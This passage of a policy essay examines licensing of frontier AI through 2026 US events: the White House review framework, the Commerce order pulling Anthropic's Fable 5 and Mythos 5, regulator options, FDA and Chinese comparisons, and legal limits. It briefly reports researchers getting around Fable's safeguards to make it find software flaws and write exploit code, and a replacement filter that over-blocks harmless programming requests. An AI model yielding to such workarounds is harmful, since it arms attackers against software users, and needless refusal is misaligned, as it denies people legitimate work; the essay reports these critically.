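The evidence from other industries is less clear. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, all of which need a charter, so licensing doesn't always leave only a handful of companies. Boeing and Airbus, by contrast, make nearly all large airliners, and each new type of aircraft needs official approval. But designing an airliner costs billions of dollars with or without a regulator, so it is difficult to tell how much the approval process adds to the barrier to entry. Frontier AI is also expensive to develop, so the effect of licensing would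 be just as difficult to isolate.

Carpenter (2024), a political scientist who has written extensively about the FDA, warns against copying drug approval too simply for AI. The product an AI regulator would approve is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and the risks may spread in a way that a drug's side effects do not.

A drug company with a newly approved medicine often has years before its patent expires and cheap copies appear, whereas the holder of an AI licence might have a few months before someone published an open model that was nearly as good. Such models help criminals get around licensing, but they would also make it harder for licensed companies to overcharge their customers.

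## Who decides, and what limits the decision

Most licensing proposals assume a regulator that understands AI and cares only about safety. Congress has not created such a regulator, but in 2026 the Trump administration took control of the release of frontier models without a licensing law. Its decisions give some idea of how officials use this power when few rules bind them.

### How the White House came to control releases

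Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to free AI companies from regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it from the public. By 5 May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

Officials first drafted an order that gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his job as White House AI czar in March, was instrumental in delaying the order. Sacks dropped his opposition once the review shrank to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump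 signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "the AI industry's latest victory".

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It set up the secret test of hacking ability and invited developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners". Under the text published in the Federal Register, this section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later clause leaves the departments' existing legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

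On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

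On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that law, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for any activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never before used one to cut off all foreigners.

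The administration therefore used a licence in the strict sense, because Anthropic would have broken the law by serving foreigners without permission. But it was an export licence, and it worked as a licence to release only because Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

Anthropic disputed the danger. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, attackers could easily get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. Officials may have known more. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions unconfirmed, anonymous claims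 that a group linked to China might have reached Mythos through the same weakness.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic also agreed to coordinate future launches with officials.

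Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flags more harmless requests from programmers. Testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes it hard to see why the public had to go without Fable for more than two weeks while Anthropic trained the new filter.

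OpenAI then previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had received no order, but it had just seen the government take Anthropic's best product off the market. According to Steptoe, there was no public list of the approved organisations and no way to apply. Altman called the restriction "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. The administration cleared the model for general release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched it the next day.

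On 4 August officials showed the companies the finished framework for voluntary reviews. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it restricts which employees can use a model during the 30 days, and requires secure storage and detailed records of who had access. Various officials, rather than a single agency, take part in each review. The White House refused to publish the document, and the companies were not allowed to copy or photograph it, so they have had to work largely from memory. Axios reported in September that the framework also lacked a process for companies to report incidents publicly.

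In late September the administration announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate its AI policy, and an accord with leading companies. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the administration has also ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

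The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some for the six companies that had signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company has until 31 December to form a team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. All of this is voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the auditing commitment by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December.

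### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration's stated aims are to strengthen the country's computer security, protect critical infrastructure and keep America's lead in AI, according to the White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when officials unveiled the September accord, the vice president praised their preference for working with companies instead of regulating them.

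A good argument for early access is that fewer hospitals and banks will be hacked if they can use a model like Mythos to repair their software a month before criminals get something similar. Informal control is also fast. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable, whereas an agency that had to hold hearings might have taken months. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress's criticism of the policy, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

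Conner nevertheless calls the result a "de facto licensing system". He argues that the reviews stopped being voluntary when the government showed what it could do to Anthropic, and that within two weeks the government had contradicted the June order's denial of any licensing. Legally, there was no contradiction, because the denial covers only the review scheme and Commerce acted under a separate law. But a company deciding whether to volunteer for review would care more about the threat than about which law authorized it.

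Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who favours regulating companies rather than models, had made the same prediction when Trump signed the order. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), published the day OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, he complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI (*Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast), so he now has an interest in the outcome.

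Secrecy makes that complaint harder to answer. The order classifies the hacking test and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In a post quoted in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". In October Conner was still asking whether the framework lets developers share their models with foreign governments, which presumably matters to Britain's AI Security Institute.

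The Brennan Center asks what happens when government testers and a developer disagree, or when the 30 days run out before the tests are finished. The rules would let the developer release the model anyway, but it would have to guess whether Commerce would take the model down again. A careful developer might therefore wait for months, while a reckless one with friends in the White House might release its model immediately.

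### Choosing a regulator

A licensing law would at least have to name who decides. The main candidates each lack something.

| Regulator | Expertise | Speed | Funding | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Has tested frontier models | Acted within three days in June | Very small testing staff | Testers now report to the White House |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons, supercomputers, secret research | Already has laboratories and cleared staff | Large budget, mostly for other work | Develops and uses AI itself |
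| New agency | Would have to hire it | Slow to start | Congress or licence fees | Depends on the law, though a president may be able to dismiss its leaders |
| Private certifiers | Can pay industry salaries | Could grow quickly | Developers' fees | Depend on the companies they judge |

Most of the bills before Congress favour the Commerce Department. Its testers know the companies and have worked on their models before release. But the centre where they work is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported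 that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A tester who depends on the White House may hesitate to fail a model that the president has praised.

Commerce also exists to promote American business. It would face pressure to approve a model that American companies could sell abroad, especially if a Chinese competitor had just released a good one.

In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal preferred the Energy Department, which runs 17 national laboratories. Scientists there can legally discuss how to build a nuclear weapon, which few private testers can. The department's nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a filter for questions about such weapons in 2025. But the laboratories also work with AI companies to speed up their own research, so the department might have to judge a supplier it needs. It also has much less experience with fraud, stolen accounts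 and other everyday misuse of chatbots.

The agencies responsible for the current reviews have problems. The Brennan Center reports that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. It adds that the Treasury, which shares responsibility for the reviews, knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead a government-wide effort. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order came with no new money. The NSA has the best hackers, but its job includes breaking into foreign computers, so it has a use for the dangerous abilities it measures.

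Government testers can offer things that nobody else can. OpenAI lists classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A company testing whether its model could help a particular terrorist group has to guess what the group already knows, whereas an intelligence agency may have read the group's messages. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of every frontier model on federal systems would give thieves an attractive target.

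A new agency could hire the right people and concentrate on safety. Hiring would take time, since good testers can earn far more at the companies. The agency would also need protection from the president. A 1935 Supreme Court ruling, Humphrey's Executor, let Congress limit the president's power to fire members of some commissions. The court reopened the question in Trump v. Slaughter, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, responded to the outcome with "Goodbye, Humphrey's Executor". Congress would have to protect the agency in other ways, such as guaranteeing its budget and requiring it to publish its testers' findings before anyone else can edit them.

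Funding the agency is the easiest problem to solve. Suppose it employed 300 specialists at a cost of $500,000 each per year, including their computers. It would need $150 million a year, or $25 million from each of six developers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than that $25 million on computing and infrastructure every six hours, on average. The law should set the fee in advance and require developers to pay it whether or not the agency grants them a license. Otherwise the agency might hesitate to refuse applications for fear of losing income.

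A sensible compromise would give the decision to a new agency, or to a testing centre inside the Commerce Department with its own budget, and require the Energy Department and the NSA to lend it experts for the secret tests. The public would then know whom to blame for a bad decision, whereas under the August framework each official in a review can say that someone else made the final decision.

### Private certifiers

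Ball proposes leaving most of the judging to private organisations. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he describes a public body that would license several certifiers with technical expertise and no ties to the industry. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards. Developers could opt in, and their certifier would audit them every year. In return, the law would protect certified developers from civil lawsuits over harm customers caused by misusing their models.

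Developers would lose the protection if they broke the certifier's rules or behaved recklessly or deceitfully. The public body would inspect the certifiers and could shut down one that ignored violations. The scheme would license the certifiers, and developers would not need permission to release a model. Private certifiers could offer salaries close to the industry's and update their standards quickly. Different certifiers could try different tests, and the better methods might spread.

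Whether developers joined would depend on how much they feared being sued. Suppose a company thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay $5 billion because a customer used its model in an attack. Protection is worth about $50 million a year to that company, so it would pay $20 million for certification. But a company that expected to win every such case would gain almost nothing from joining. Courts have hardly begun to decide when a developer is responsible for a customer's crime, so nobody knows which company is right. A foreign developer with no property in America to lose would also have little reason to join.

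Ball's scheme would also leave victims with less compensation. A hospital that loses $30 million to ransomware usually can't collect from the gang, and under the scheme it usually couldn't collect from a certified developer either, even if better safeguards would have prevented the attack. Legislators could reduce this unfairness by making certified developers pay into a compensation fund.

The bigger danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they wanted to sell, and could switch to another agency if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed. A public body could avoid this by assigning certifiers to developers at random and rotating them every few years, even if developers still paid for the certification.

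The six companies that signed the White House accord will choose their own auditors, and the published commitments do not provide for a public body to check them. Ball's version is much stricter.

### What drug approval can teach

Senators and AI researchers have often pointed to the FDA as a model for an AI regulator. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for rules that require a company to run a minimum set of experiments and to get the government's permission, which depends at least partly on the results. OpenAI's current proposal for compulsory testing without a veto has only the first requirement. The June export order had only the second, since Anthropic had no list of experiments to complete.

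Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's approach would transfer easily to AI. They argue that AI products are hard to define, that their harms are hard to estimate, and that many organisations share the work. A drug company controls a pill from formula to packaging. With AI, one company may train the model, a second may adapt it for law firms, and a third may connect it to software that can send emails and move money. The agency might approve the model and never see the combination that a fraudster uses. They recommend that governments learn from lighter regulation and improve their tests before attempting full approval.

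Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to speed up reviews, and the agency aims to decide on an ordinary application in about ten months. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even so, an AI agency with 30 days to test a model and no good reason for an extension would probably approve some models it had not finished testing.

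Drug approval is weakest on misuse. In 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a strong painkiller in slow-release tablets. The original label said slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse, but people soon learned to crush the tablets and get the whole dose at once. The trials had shown that the drug relieved pain in patients who took it as directed, so the agency learned little from them about people who wouldn't. An AI regulator that tested only ordinary use would make the same mistake, and a way around a model's safeguards can spread online within hours.

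The United States controls dangerous medicines at several points. The FDA approves the drug, another agency limits how much companies can make, and doctors and pharmacists must register. Even so, hundreds of thousands of Americans have died of opioid overdoses. Similarly, approving an AI model before release would be a poor substitute for monitoring how people use it afterwards.

### China's approval system

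China already has something close to licensing. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, filing works as approval, because officials test the models themselves and can delay a launch until they are satisfied. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

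A technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard the following year, explains what a company has to test. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image;
- discrimination;
- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets;
- infringements of people's rights, including their privacy;
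- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

The company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It then draws a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In another test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. It must also answer at least 95 per cent of a set of harmless questions, including some about Chinese politics and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

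That last requirement is good, and an American agency could borrow it. It would discourage filters like the one on Fable, which blocks routine programming requests. But the pass marks are far too low for the worst kinds of misuse. A model could give 50 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions it should refuse and still pass. That failure rate might be tolerable for rude jokes about officials, but not for instructions on spreading a disease.

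The tests also show that the government fears political dissent most. A chatbot that praised a banned protest movement would quickly get its developer into trouble, but the standard has no detailed test of whether a model could guide a novice through making a virus. The rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so they also do little about foreigners who download a Chinese model and run it without the company's filters.

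China requires approval before release, and its developers are only months behind the American ones. This undermines the claim that such a requirement would stop a country's AI industry from competing. China's experience gives more support to those who fear censorship, since officials who gained the power to test chatbots before launch used it to control what chatbots say about the government.

### How a government could abuse the power

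American officials could do something similar more quietly. The Center for American Progress notes that Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", and it worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. The developer would have reason to keep quiet if complaining might delay its next product. The best protection is to list in the law the dangers the agency can consider, as the four senators did in 2024, and to forbid any condition that depends on the opinions in a model's answers. The agency would also have to publish its conditions so outsiders could spot a political one.

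Favouritism would be harder to prove. If the White House lets one bank use a powerful model before another, the first can repair its software while the second remains exposed. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election but not its Democratic counterpart, or delaying a model when the president's family had invested in a competitor. Nobody has shown that either has happened. But the June order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* cites a law firm that advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of being chosen.

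Organisations should be able to apply for early access under published criteria, and the agency should publish a list of the organisations it accepts. It could delay publication for a few months if the names would help attackers choose targets. Officials with a financial interest in a developer should not take part in decisions about it or its rivals.

Companies may also end up controlling the regulator. The June order directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Industry representatives returned a draft with corrections, while companies the White House hadn't invited couldn't see it. The Brennan Center adds that some developers made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. People also move between government and the AI industry, as Ball did when he went from the White House to a think tank and then to OpenAI.

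An ordinary rule-making process would make capture less likely. The agency would publish a draft, and hospitals, small developers and independent researchers could comment on it before it took effect. The agency could also require its senior staff to wait two years before joining a company they had regulated. This would make hiring harder, because many good testers will expect to work in the industry again. The agency might therefore reserve the longest waits for those who decide on licences.

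The current system also leaves developers to guess what will satisfy officials. One person who knew about the framework told Axios that its definition of a covered model amounted to the government saying "you know what I mean". The government could end much of the guessing by publishing its criteria and setting a deadline for each decision, while still keeping the test questions secret.

The most worrying possibility is that the government itself misuses AI. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to drop two contract restrictions on using Claude, one for mass surveillance inside the United States and the other for lethal weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. Anthropic refused. In February the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US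 government* reports that the department has since signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and several other companies.

Defence officials can reasonably argue that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how the armed forces fight. They could also buy from another company. Punishing the company that refused is harder to defend, and a federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. The administration was still fighting the case in August.

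Four months after that designation, the same government ordered Anthropic's best models off the market. Allies of the administration deny any connection, and the Amazon report gave officials a separate reason to act. Steptoe quotes Ball, who couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". That uncertainty does harm even if the motive was innocent, because a developer that needs the government's permission to sell its products will hesitate to refuse to help it spy on people.

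A licensing law should bar the agency from considering how a developer deals with the government as a customer. The departments that buy AI for soldiers, spies and police should have no vote on licences. The law could also apply the licence's rules on records and safeguards to government users, with inspectors who report to Congress. These measures would give employees and judges clear evidence if someone broke the law, though they would not stop a president who was willing to break it.

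### What American law allows

A president can't create a compulsory licensing system alone. Just Security's essay on the June order argues that courts would quickly block one unless an existing or new law authorized it, and the order cites no such law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic importance, and since 2024 judges have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

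Export law avoids part of this problem because Congress passed it. But Congress wrote it to stop dangerous goods and knowledge from leaving the country, so it is poorly suited to preventing misuse. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, export law would have done nothing about an American criminal using Fable. It also generally exempts software that its maker has already published for everyone, so Commerce would struggle to use it against open-weight models.

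The government's decisions are also hard to challenge. The 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. The June executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials kept a developer waiting for months, it would have little basis to sue, because the scheme is voluntary and the government has promised developers nothing.

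Free speech is the other main limit. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, meaning rules that require permission before speaking or publishing. Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is unsettled. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning may not extend to a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that no person can read. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

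A licensing requirement would have a better chance in court if it dealt only with what a model can do, not with the views it expresses. Refusing to license a model because it can hack into power stations is more like regulating a tool than regulating speech. A court would almost certainly strike down a refusal based on the model's criticism of the president, because that is censorship.

In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to prevent a showing, and prove there that the film was unprotected. If courts did treat a model's release as speech, an AI agency under the same rule would have to prove that the model was dangerous. Licensing would then lose its main advantage, which is that the applicant has to satisfy the agency. The agency could still require a developer to hand over its test results, but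 doubtful cases would go in the developer's favour.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to override the decision. The override is the least useful of these because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. Congress could instead make each restriction expire automatically after, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it. Federal judges already hear secret evidence when they approve surveillance of suspected spies, and they could do so here. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had until 12 July 2026 to convince a judge that Fable was dangerous, and Anthropic could have shown the judge that older models found the same flaws.
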